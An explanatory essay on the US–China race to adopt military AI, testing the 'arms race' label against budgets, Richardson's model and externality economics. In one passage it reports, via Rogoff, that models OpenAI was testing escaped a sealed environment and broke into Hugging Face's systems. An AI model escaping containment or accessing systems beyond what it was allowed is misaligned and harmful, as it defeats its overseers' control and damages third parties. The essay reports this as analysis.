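# Races between states to adopt AI, and what earlier technology races show about them

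## How governments are adopting AI, and why they call it a race

Governments are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) in their armed forces, intelligence services and offices. Adoption means putting to use a technology that somebody has already built. The United States and China attract most of the attention, and in each country people close to the armed forces have written that they worry the other is ahead or soon will be. That worry is one reason adoption is happening quickly. It is also why American officials describe adoption as a race, in which a government that stops to test AI or write rules falls behind a rival that does not.

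The phrase "AI race" conflates contests that have different leaders and rules. The contest over invention is to train the most capable model. This contest shaped American policy under President Biden. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that officials wanted the United States to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system as able as a person at most intellectual work) before China, and that they limited chip exports to hold China back.

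Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or across the world, depends on price and openness as well as quality. China does well at diffusion. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from more than a year. It also notes that in April 2026, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models, were Chinese.

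Government adoption of AI depends on contracts, security approvals, access to data and training. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank, says the Pentagon has historically been weak in these areas rather than in invention. (FPRI also uses "diffusion" for the path from experiment to trusted use inside an army, which is the same as adoption.) A lead in one AI contest does not carry over into the next. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) warn that American companies can have the best models while the American military still falls behind in using them. But the contests do affect one another. They also found the Chinese military asking for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek,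 which had trained them on American hardware.

### What governments use it for

Office work is the largest use by number of users. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff commercial chatbots for drafting, summarising and other administrative tasks. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported a senior official's September count that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of the second Trump administration. Staff have also built about 100,000 agents on the portal, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

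Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, told a conference in November 2026 that an agent his team built had cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. He said the team built it in a tent at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports the figure, which is the team's own and measures time rather than accuracy.

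Targeting is the highest-stakes use of AI. During the war with Iran in 2026, US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders sort battlefield information and choose what to strike. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) takes this as proof that AI is now central to how the US fights wars. The use of AI for planning is at an earlier stage. In a strategy issued in January, the Department of War (2026) set up a project called Agent Network to develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to executing a "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it.

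Some of the most specific public examples of AI for drones and intelligence analysis are requests from the Chinese military. One request that Probasco and colleagues found was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to translate Ukrainian documents, recognise the voices of key leaders in recordings, and write weekly and monthly intelligence reports automatically. The requests don't show whether the military has obtained any of these systems.

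### The American memorandum of January 2026

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, signed the strategy on 9 January 2026 as a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's senior leaders. In it, he orders the department to become an "AI-first" force. He writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins".

Although the document describes a race, its unclassified text does not mention China. Hegseth refers only to adversaries and the enemy, and he ties his deadline to when American AI companies release their models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and buyers must make this a primary criterion when they choose models. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told WashingtonExec (2026) that this was "an extraordinary pace" for a department that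 had spent years building frameworks for testing and assurance.

In practice the Pentagon has moved more slowly, at least with new suppliers. When GenAI.mil opened with Google's Gemini, officials said other companies' models would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported their arrival on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later. A dispute over contract terms kept Claude off the portal. Admitting a new company to a secure network is probably harder than updating a model already there, so the delay does not settle whether 30 days is feasible, but it is a reason not to read the memorandum as a description of the Pentagon's actual pace.

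Hegseth also lists "blockers" he wants removed, including limits on data sharing, contracting and hiring rules, test and evaluation, certification, and authorisations to operate, which are the security sign-offs a system needs before it can run on a military network. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive, case by case, any requirement that does not come from statute. Tillipman pointed out that the memorandum contains no compensating controls, such as extra monitoring of a system that has skipped a test. FPRI broadly welcomes the strategy but wants each waiver to come with continuous evaluation and an audit trail.

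Hegseth went a little further in a speech that month at SpaceX's site in Texas. In the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he describes barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Armies normally test equipment to find operational risks, but Hegseth treats the time a test takes as a danger in itself, because the enemy may use that time.

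The memorandum defines success largely as uptake. Hegseth calls adoption rates and cycle time "decisive variables". The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month, and future funding is to depend on measured usage and effect on the mission. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. A commander who doubts that a tool helps therefore has a reason to use it anyway. Usage is much easier to measure than effect on the mission, but even the Pentagon's usage figures conflict. On 22 September 2026, one official said that 1.7 million people had ever used GenAI.mil. A day later, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, another said that up to 2 million used it each week.

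In the memorandum's most quoted line, Hegseth writes that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He does not define alignment, which usually means the fit between what an AI system does and what the people responsible for it want. The unclassified text contains no estimate of either risk, so readers cannot check the comparison. The line also covers very different uses of AI, from ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, which helps staff with travel forms, to Agent Network, which is meant to reach as far as the kill chain. A mistake on a travel form wastes someone's afternoon, so speed may be worth the risk there but not in Agent Network.

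Defense One (2026) also reported that the strategy does not mention the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Hegseth instead directs officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services, so that suppliers' usage policies cannot rule out lawful military applications.

### What is known of China

Evidence about China is more indirect, and the best of it comes from procurement documents. Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick the requests out of a larger set of procurement documents, then read a large share by hand, concentrating on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

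The requests cover every domain of war. Many are for finding ships and submarines or tracking satellites, where the PLA sees American advantages that it wants to reduce. Others are for decision-support systems, software that gathers information and proposes options to a commander. Most of the requests have small budgets, deadlines of three to six months are common, and none is for a major weapons system. The paper interprets this as trial buying, in which the PLA expects many projects to fail and wants to find out quickly which ones.

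The requests cannot show whether the military adopted the systems it asked for. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know which proposals led to working systems, or how well any system performs. Classified requests are missing from the set. Outsiders cannot easily check the paper's reading of the public ones, which have since gone offline and are not cited individually. A companion study, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, comes closer to measuring adoption by looking at contracts the PLA awarded over the same two years. It covers 2,857 award notices and 1,560 winning organisations, of which only 338 won more than once. The large number of one-time winners is consistent with wide experimentation, but the study does not show how much of the work reached soldiers.

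At a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the armed forces to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Xi tied this to the goals that the PLA must meet by its centenary in 2027. He also asked for rigorous, combat-oriented test and evaluation, which Hegseth lists among the blockers, and his call to proceed "gradually" differs sharply from "speed wins". An official summary of a speech is weak evidence of how an army behaves, but this one doesn't support the idea that Chinese leaders have publicly abandoned caution.

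Chinese doctrine on command is also cautious, at least as written. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the newspaper of the commission that runs the armed forces. Articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or bears responsibility for it, rose 3.4-fold, from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while coverage of AI as a whole grew about 2.6-fold. The newspaper's writers let machines sort data and draft options but reserve the decision for a person, arguing that only a person can bear the responsibility of war.

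Lim's count rests on keywords rather than a close reading of each article, and nothing appears in the paper without official approval. The count therefore shows what the institution has committed itself to, and Lim does not claim that officers believe it. Lim also sees a contradiction, since Xi's purges of the high command have removed five of the six members appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, leaving few experienced commanders to make decisions. On this reading, Xi's distrust of the officer corps explains both the purges and the turn to AI, which is meant partly to make up for the officers' shortcomings. Probasco and colleagues likewise report that the PLA wants decision-support systems to compensate for weaknesses it perceives in its officers.

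If that is right, it weakens any argument that treats Chinese adoption as a response to American adoption. An army that buys decision software because its leader distrusts its officers has a reason to keep buying it regardless of what the Pentagon does.

Other states are competing too. Probasco and colleagues mention Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems and Ukraine's Delta among the tools that militaries use to support decisions. NATO runs an accelerator that connects start-ups with its members' armed forces. Russia contributes its experience with drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026) relays a report in *The Economist* that Chinese soldiers have trained in unmanned warfare at a Russian base near Volgograd.

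### Why each side keeps going

Officials in both capitals can see that moving fast has drawbacks. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has terms to describe why they might hurry anyway.

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. For example, if everyone drives on the right, a driver who moves to the left would risk a collision and gain nothing. Everyone driving on the left would be just as stable, so there can be more than one equilibrium, and people can be stuck in a worse one.

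In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (refusing to hold back) whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two armies can each field a new targeting model now or test it for a year first, and each does better by fielding it now, whether or not the other waits. Both field it now, neither gains an edge, and both rely on an untested model.

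In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) applies the term to the United States and China, on the grounds that both would be safer with restraint in military AI, but each speeds up to avoid falling victim to the other. The term also implies that each government would continue even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Fear of falling victim does not establish that, because a frightened government might be glad to stop if it could be sure the other had.

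In a security dilemma, a step one state takes to make itself safer makes another less safe, and the other responds out of fear. The PLA, worried about American submarines near China's coast, asks for AI that can find them. Probasco and colleagues read the requests and advise Washington to invest in deception and counter-sensing. They add that China's short deadlines give Washington another reason to reform its slow purchasing.

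Neither government in that example needs to want a war, or even an advantage. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article based on the same kind of documents, describes a cycle in which each country drives the other to escalate, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* shows that there was also anxiety on the Chinese side. In the 59 articles it draws on, published between 2020 and 2022, many of the Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics feared that the PLA was behind the American military in fielding AI.

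In an August 2026 column, Kenneth Rogoff, a Harvard professor and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, describes the two countries as "locked in an arms race which neither side is willing to slow", with safety giving way to speed. The site that reprinted the column wrote in its headline, which begins *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments*, that governments are adopting AI faster than they can manage it. Together, the column and the headline imply that governments are adopting AI too fast to manage because neither side will slow first.

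Rogoff's main example is about developing AI, not governments adopting it. Models that OpenAI was testing got out of a sealed environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Rogoff also focuses on invention when answering the argument that regulation would give China the lead, reasoning that if China can copy or steal each American breakthrough, the lead never lasts and the race never ends. This is less persuasive for adoption, because a rival can copy a model far more easily than an army's data, training and habits.

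The American unwillingness to slow down is on the record. In September 2026, shortly before Xi was due in the United States, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, answered calls from several heads of AI companies for slower development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. The public evidence that China refuses to slow down is much weaker, consisting of a set of procurement requests with short deadlines and an instruction from Xi to proceed gradually.

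## Whether the competition is an arms race

Capri and Rogoff both call the competition between the United States and China an arms race. In everyday speech, the term may mean only that two countries are in a hurry. Political scientists use it more strictly, so the label can be checked against budgets.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies to AI a strict definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. For Wallace, an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The rivalry must cause the growth, so spending that rises because of domestic pressures does not count. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace considered 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, to be normal growth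 in military spending. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

By this standard, a state that modernises its forces with a particular rival in mind is not yet in an arms race. Other scholars set a different threshold or none, but Scharre reports that most of them also look for unusually rapid growth.

### Richardson's model

The English mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson published a model in 1939 of how such growth might feed on itself. Two states each hold a stock of arms, and three things change it. A state adds arms in proportion to what its rival holds (the reaction). It sheds them in proportion to what it already holds itself, because arms are expensive (the burden). And it adds a fixed amount whatever the rival holds, which Richardson called grievance. For state A:

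change in A's arms = (reaction × B's arms) − (burden × A's arms) + grievance

State B follows the same rule with the letters swapped.

If both states have a reaction of 0.5, a burden of 1 and a grievance of 10, their arms hold steady at 20 units each, because the reaction and the grievance each add 10 and the burden takes away 20. They build up if both hold less than that and cut back if both hold more. If the reaction is 1.2 instead, it adds more than the burden takes away at every level of arms, so the build-up never stops. For two identical states, arming settles if the burden is larger than the reaction and otherwise keeps growing.

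If both states start with nothing and adjust once a year, each one's stock goes as follows:

| Year | Reaction 0.5 | Reaction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

Even the pair that is about to level off grows by 50% in the second year, so a year or two of very fast growth is poor evidence that a race will not level off.

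The model also shows why Wallace needed a condition about causes. If the reaction is zero and the constant is 20, each state still ends up with 20 units, although the two ignore each other. That constant could come from domestic contractors or ambitious generals as easily as from a grievance against a foreign state. The two cases differ only when one side slows down. In the first example, if A's constant drops from 10 to 0, A's stock falls to about 6.7 and B's falls to about 13.3, even though nothing has changed inside B. If B had been ignoring A, its stock would have stayed at 20.

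### The spending test in 2021

Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the United States and China arguably met Wallace's conditions on comparability and interdependence, but their competition did not meet the condition on spending. Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, had counted about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7% of the total.

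Wallace's thresholds are for growth in the whole budget, so AI's share of the budget can't be compared with them directly, but it does limit how much of that growth AI could have caused. With AI at 0.7% of the budget, spending on it would have had to grow about eightfold in a single year to raise total budget growth from 5% to 10%.

Scharre held to this view in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. He put AI at about 1% of the defence budget, apparently from the same Bloomberg work, and said "That's not even a priority." He preferred the term "adoption competition", because both countries have access to roughly the same AI, while the American military is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier in using it. He argued that the six-to-twelve-month lead of American laboratories therefore matters very little, and that the outcome depends on which army works out how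 to use the technology. He thought it unclear who had the advantage.

### The drone budget of 2026

Six months after that interview, the Pentagon sent Congress a request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) that makes the 2021 figures look outdated. DAWG is a small office that tests drones and the software for coordinating them. It took over Replicator, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but which fell short of that goal. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, describes software that often failed to identify targets in exercises or to coordinate fleets of vehicles.

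DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. The Pentagon's total request was $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the year before.

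A rise of 42% is far above Wallace's threshold, even allowing for inflation, but most of it has little to do with AI. The figures imply a fiscal 2026 budget of about $1.06 trillion and an increase of about $440 billion. DAWG accounts for roughly an eighth of that increase, and without it the request would still have grown by about 37%. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) lists other large items, including $47 billion to expand munitions production and more than $48 billion for critical minerals.

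DAWG's increase alone would have added about five percentage points to the American defence budget's growth, as much as Wallace expected the whole budget to grow in a normal year. Scharre's argument that AI spending was too small to matter doesn't apply to this request, at least if the drone money counts as AI spending.

The 240-fold figure also overstates the change, because the Pentagon was already buying drones through other offices. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reports that officials sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems across the department in fiscal 2026 and $53.6 billion for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" in fiscal 2027. This fairer comparison gives about a fourfold rise, though the categories do not match exactly.

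### How much of it is AI

The phrase "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" covers airframes, boats, motors and supply as well as software. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told reporters that the drone and counter-drone money was all for existing systems and technologies, and his breakdown did not separate the software from the machines it flies. Scharre told Rodriguez that most drones on the front in Ukraine are still remotely controlled. Such drones may contain very little AI, and an army can buy many of them without adopting AI.

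The same request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. This is about 3% of the $1.5 trillion request. Counting all the DAWG money as AI spending too raises the share to nearly 7%. The true share is probably between the two, excluding any AI spending in other programmes. Both figures are several times the 0.7% share in fiscal 2020, although that earlier figure covered only research and development.

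Another, more basic reason AI is harder to count than ships is that software is hard to observe. The same drone can be a remote-controlled toy or part of a coordinated swarm, depending on its software, and a satellite photograph will not show which. Scharre gives the example of two armies that each have an algorithm for controlling swarms. Neither has a good way to find out whose is better without fighting. In Richardson's model, each state reacts to its rival's stock of arms, but a state reacting to a rival's software has to guess how good that software is.

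### What Congress has granted

The Pentagon may not get to spend all the money it requested for DAWG. Only $1 billion was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can pass the Senate by a simple majority. Hurst said such money was more flexible and suited one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* called the choice a gamble, because the Republicans might lose a chamber in the November elections, and suggested that the fiscal 2027 surge might last only one year.

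The gamble appears to have failed. In July, House Republicans proposed a reconciliation framework with only $60 billion for defence, compared with the $350 billion the White House wanted. The Senate did not vote on a framework before the elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. In early December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was probably no longer an option, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by "different vehicles", as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports.

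That leaves the ordinary spending bills, which include much less for DAWG. House appropriators approved $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. Senate appropriators would add $3 billion, spread across the armed services, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even the House figure would more than quadruple DAWG's budget, but neither bill is law. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that by 30 November Congress had enacted none of its 12 annual spending bills, and that the government was running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. As of early December 2026, Congress has granted essentially none of the increase.

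The total will probably shrink too. Senator Chris Coons, who is in line to chair the Senate's defence spending panel, expects it to be "closer to a trillion than $1.5 [trillion]", according to Defense Daily's *Coons*. If Congress settled on $1.1 trillion, for instance, the budget would grow by about 4% over fiscal 2026 before inflation, no more than Wallace's normal rate.

Money can also arrive much faster than a military can use it. Congress passed a smaller reconciliation bill for defence in 2025. Almost a year later, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds, as senators complain in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

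### What China spends

Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once, and nobody outside the Chinese government can show that China's spending on military AI is growing abnormally. *US, China race to build AI weapons* (Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, April 2026) reported that some researchers thought China was spending about as much as the United States. It did not name the researchers or explain the estimate, and it noted that military AI budgets are classified. Even if the estimate is right, similar levels of spending would not show similar growth.

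China's government announced a 7.2% increase in its overall military budget in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025. That rate is above what Wallace considered normal and below what he considered an arms race. The official figure probably leaves out a good deal of spending, so true growth could be higher or lower.

President Trump gave a far larger figure in a December 2026 post, writing that China spends $4 trillion on its armed forces, including subsidies (reported in Russian in Minval Politika's *Трамп потребовал для Пентагона рекордные $1,5 трлн*). That would be about a fifth of China's annual output. He gave no source and was urging Congress to pass his budget without cuts, so the figure is better evidence of how American politicians use China in budget fights than of what China spends.

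### Whether the rivalry causes the growth

The best public example of one side reacting to the other is the American response to a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Xi Jinping used the parade to show off several models of drone that could fly autonomously into battle alongside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told Frenkel and colleagues that the Pentagon concluded its own programme was behind. Officials then pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a defence start-up, began making similar-looking drones at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official said the early start was part of an effort to close the gap.

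This is what Richardson's reaction term describes, and officials rarely say it so directly. But Anduril had a schedule before the parade, so the parade may explain the three months it gained but not the factory itself. Replicator was also two years old by then. By the end of September, less than a month after the parade, the press was reporting that DAWG had taken over Replicator's work, a change that had more to do with Replicator's missed targets than with anything in Beijing.

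The American build-up can still be a response to China even though it began before the parade. The Biden administration designed Replicator largely with the Pacific in mind, and officials worried that China might try to seize Taiwan as early as 2027. The parade itself came too late and was too small an event to explain the build-up.

American officials also cite other wars to justify the spending. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters on the request with Hurst, pointed to Ukraine, where drones fight drones and designs change in weeks. At a Senate hearing in May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was asked whether the rules on autonomous weapons had kept pace with DAWG's growth. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he said the rules needed updating, partly because of what adversaries could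 now do and partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. He wanted autonomous systems to find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, for example, and interceptors to stop Chinese hypersonic missiles.

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which also draw on Ukraine's experience. A four-star officer would lead it, with some of the armed services' powers over budgets and purchasing. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth said Ukraine had shown the need for a system built to adapt, rather than for any one type of drone. Ryan notes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that Ukraine and Russia had each set up a drone organisation first. In copying Ukraine, the United States is learning from the war of a country it has armed, which does not fit Wallace's picture of two rivals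 driving each other's spending.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and 7 January for sending a nominee to the president. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create a command without new legislation, but the special purchasing and budget powers may require it. A Senate committee has drafted a proposal for a similar command, while the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as shaky.

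Pressures inside the United States could instead explain much of the growth. Companies that sell drones gain from bigger drone budgets, and some of their founders are close to the people who set priorities. On the day he announced the command, Hegseth named Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, to help lead a study of future warfare that will identify gaps in American capabilities. Anduril makes products that could fill such gaps. The appointments came five months after the $54.6 billion request, so they cannot have caused it. They show that vendors have access to decisions, but not that vendors drive the budget.

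The evidence for domestic politics is stronger, at least on timing and size. The administration asked for a one-time sum of $350 billion in the last year in which it could count on a Republican Congress. In November Trump urged senators to pass the package before Democrats took over in January. No change in China's forces explains that deadline. Domestic politics has also held the growth back. Mesa reports that the package's biggest obstacles came from within Trump's own party, and the House passed the smaller July framework by only two votes.

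Foreign and domestic causes are also hard to separate, because politicians use claims about foreign rivals for domestic ends. Trump made his $4 trillion claim about a rival in order to win a vote at home. China's requests for systems to find American submarines look like a response to the United States, but its purchases meant to make up for officers Xi distrusts do not.

If Congress refuses most of the money, what China does next will provide something like the test that Richardson's model suggests. If the Chinese build-up slows in response, that would point to rivalry as the cause, while a build-up that continues regardless would point to causes inside China. Classified budgets would make either result difficult to see.

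### Which conditions the competition meets

The United States and China are comparable powers, and each plans its forces with the other in mind. Scharre's 2021 judgement on those two conditions still looks right. The American budget request shows abnormal growth, but nothing Congress has passed does, and there is no reliable evidence of such growth in Chinese spending on AI. On the public record, therefore, the competition does not meet the condition that both sides' outlays grow abnormally at the same time. It partly meets the causal condition, since American officials did react to Chinese drones, but Ukraine, Iran and the congressional calendar explain much of the rest. By Wallace's definition this is not an arms race, or not yet. It would come much closer if Vought found another way to fund the request and China's budget also jumped.

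"Adoption competition" is a more accurate name than "arms race", but Scharre still thinks the competition is dangerous and prefers to call it a security dilemma. Wallace's spending test was designed for battleships and missiles, which cost more the faster a state builds them. Adopting AI faster need not cost more. When the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board waives a testing requirement, soldiers get a system sooner and the department may even save money, so Wallace's test would not detect the faster adoption.

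## The race as an externality, and how economists would correct it

Waiving a test can save the Pentagon money, but part of the resulting harm may fall on people who have no say in the waiver, including people in other countries. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to someone other than the party whose action causes it. They have several standard ways to correct externalities, but most rely on a government, so they are harder to use when governments are causing the harm.

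The textbook case is a polluting factory. The owner decides how much to make based on the factory's own costs and sales. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, lists what the owner leaves out, such as worse lives for people near the smokestack, higher health care costs and lost tourism. An extra unit of output therefore costs society more than it costs the owner, and the factory produces too much. Internalising the harm means making the owner take it into account, through a tax or some other means, which gives the owner a reason to produce less.

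The British economist Arthur Pigou set out this reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, without using the word "externality". He described factory smoke as a "heavy uncharged loss on the community", which included damage to buildings and spending on laundry and artificial light. He also argued that if an investment abroad led a country to fight a war or prepare for one, that cost should be subtracted from the investor's return, and he thought the result could easily be negative.

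### Lost standing and shared accidents

Some harms exist only because people compete. Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, gives the example of job interviews in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (2004). If some candidates buy expensive suits, the others make a worse impression, although their own clothes have not changed. If they buy better suits too, everyone has spent more and nobody's chances have improved. Frank calls this a positional externality, in which one person's rise in relative standing harms rivals.

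In Frank's example of cars, one person's purchase both lowers other people's standing and puts them in physical danger. A heavy car protects the people inside it but endangers everyone else on the road. He writes that the odds of dying in a collision rise about fivefold if the other vehicle is one of the largest sport utility vehicles. A family that buys a heavier car in response is acting sensibly, but its purchase puts other families in more danger.

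*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) calls this kind of conflict "structurally identical" to a military arms race. Two rival nations divide their money between weapons and ordinary consumption. Being poorer than a rival is uncomfortable, but being less well armed could end a country's independence, so each buys more weapons, and both end up poorer and no safer. The argument requires weapons to be more positional than consumption, meaning that having less than a rival matters more for weapons. If it mattered equally for both, Frank notes, the two pressures would cancel out and there would be no race.

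Countries that hurry to adopt AI cut back on testing more than on consumption. A well-tested system benefits a country whatever its rivals do, while much of the benefit of fielding a system early comes from having it before they do. Frank's condition therefore probably holds for AI, though less strongly than for suits. An army can lose battles because its weapons are unreliable, so even a very competitive army has a reason to test.

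The danger to others comes from accidents. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) collect cases in which one state's haste over a new technology endangered its rivals and neutral countries. Criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the American government had built. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and early-warning systems on both sides of the Cold War falsely reported nuclear attacks. For AI, they imagine a system that misreads intelligence, concludes that an attack is imminent and recommends striking first. The resulting war would harm both countries. The historical cases show that this kind of harm crosses borders, but because they did not involve AI, they do not show how often AI would cause it.

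A state that rushes to adopt AI therefore harms its rivals in both ways. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes both harms among companies and nations: when one speeds up, its competitors come under pressure to keep their position, and the risk rises for all of them.

A fast adopter also helps its rivals. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case of a benefit that its producers aren't paid for, because inventors often cannot patent their improvements or keep them secret. He added that people improve a method sooner when they can watch it in operation. The United States learned this way when it drew on Ukraine's drone organisation for its own planned command. Rivals can also learn from failures. Press reports of Replicator's software failures gave every other army a list of things to test. Armies keep many of their failures secret, so these lessons probably spread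 less than they do in business. But a state ignores such benefits when it chooses its speed, just as it ignores the harms, and ignoring the benefits alone would lead it to adopt too slowly.

### A worked example

Suppose two identical states each choose a speed of adoption, h. State i's payoff depends on its own speed and on the speed of the other state, j:

payoff of i = a·h_i + b(h_i − h_j) − (c/2)h_i² − d(h_i + h_j)

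The first term is the state's own benefit from adopting AI, such as quicker paperwork, with a = 6. The second is relative standing, with b = 4, so a state gains when it is ahead and loses the same amount when it is behind. The third is the cost of hurrying, with c = 1, which rises more steeply as speed increases. The last is harm from accidents, with d = 2. Each state suffers from accidents caused by its own speed and by its rival's.

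When a state chooses alone, it gains 6 in direct benefit and 4 in standing from each extra unit of speed and loses 2 to accidents, for a net gain of 8. The cost of hurrying rises with speed. At speed h, a small increase adds h per unit to that cost, so the state speeds up until h = 8. The rival's speed does not affect this calculation, so 8 is the best choice whatever the rival does. With both at 8, each gets 48 + 0 − 32 − 32 = −16. Both would be better off if neither adopted AI, since each would then get 0.

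If the two states chose their speeds together, they would ignore standing, because whatever one gained by leading, the other would lose. They would also count the accident harm to both. An extra unit of speed would then bring 6 in benefits and 4 in accident harm, a gain of 2, so they would stop at h = 2. Each would get 12 + 0 − 2 − 8 = 2.

If one state stays at 2 while the other moves at 8, the slow state gets 12 − 24 − 2 − 20 = −34 and the fast one gets 48 + 24 − 32 − 20 = 20. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

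| | B at speed 2 | B at speed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A at speed 2 | 2, 2 | −34, 20 |
| A at speed 8 | 20, −34 | −16, −16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by 18 at the higher speed whichever speed B chooses, and the same is true for B. Yet both prefer the outcome where they both choose the lower speed (top left) to the one where they both choose the higher speed (bottom right).

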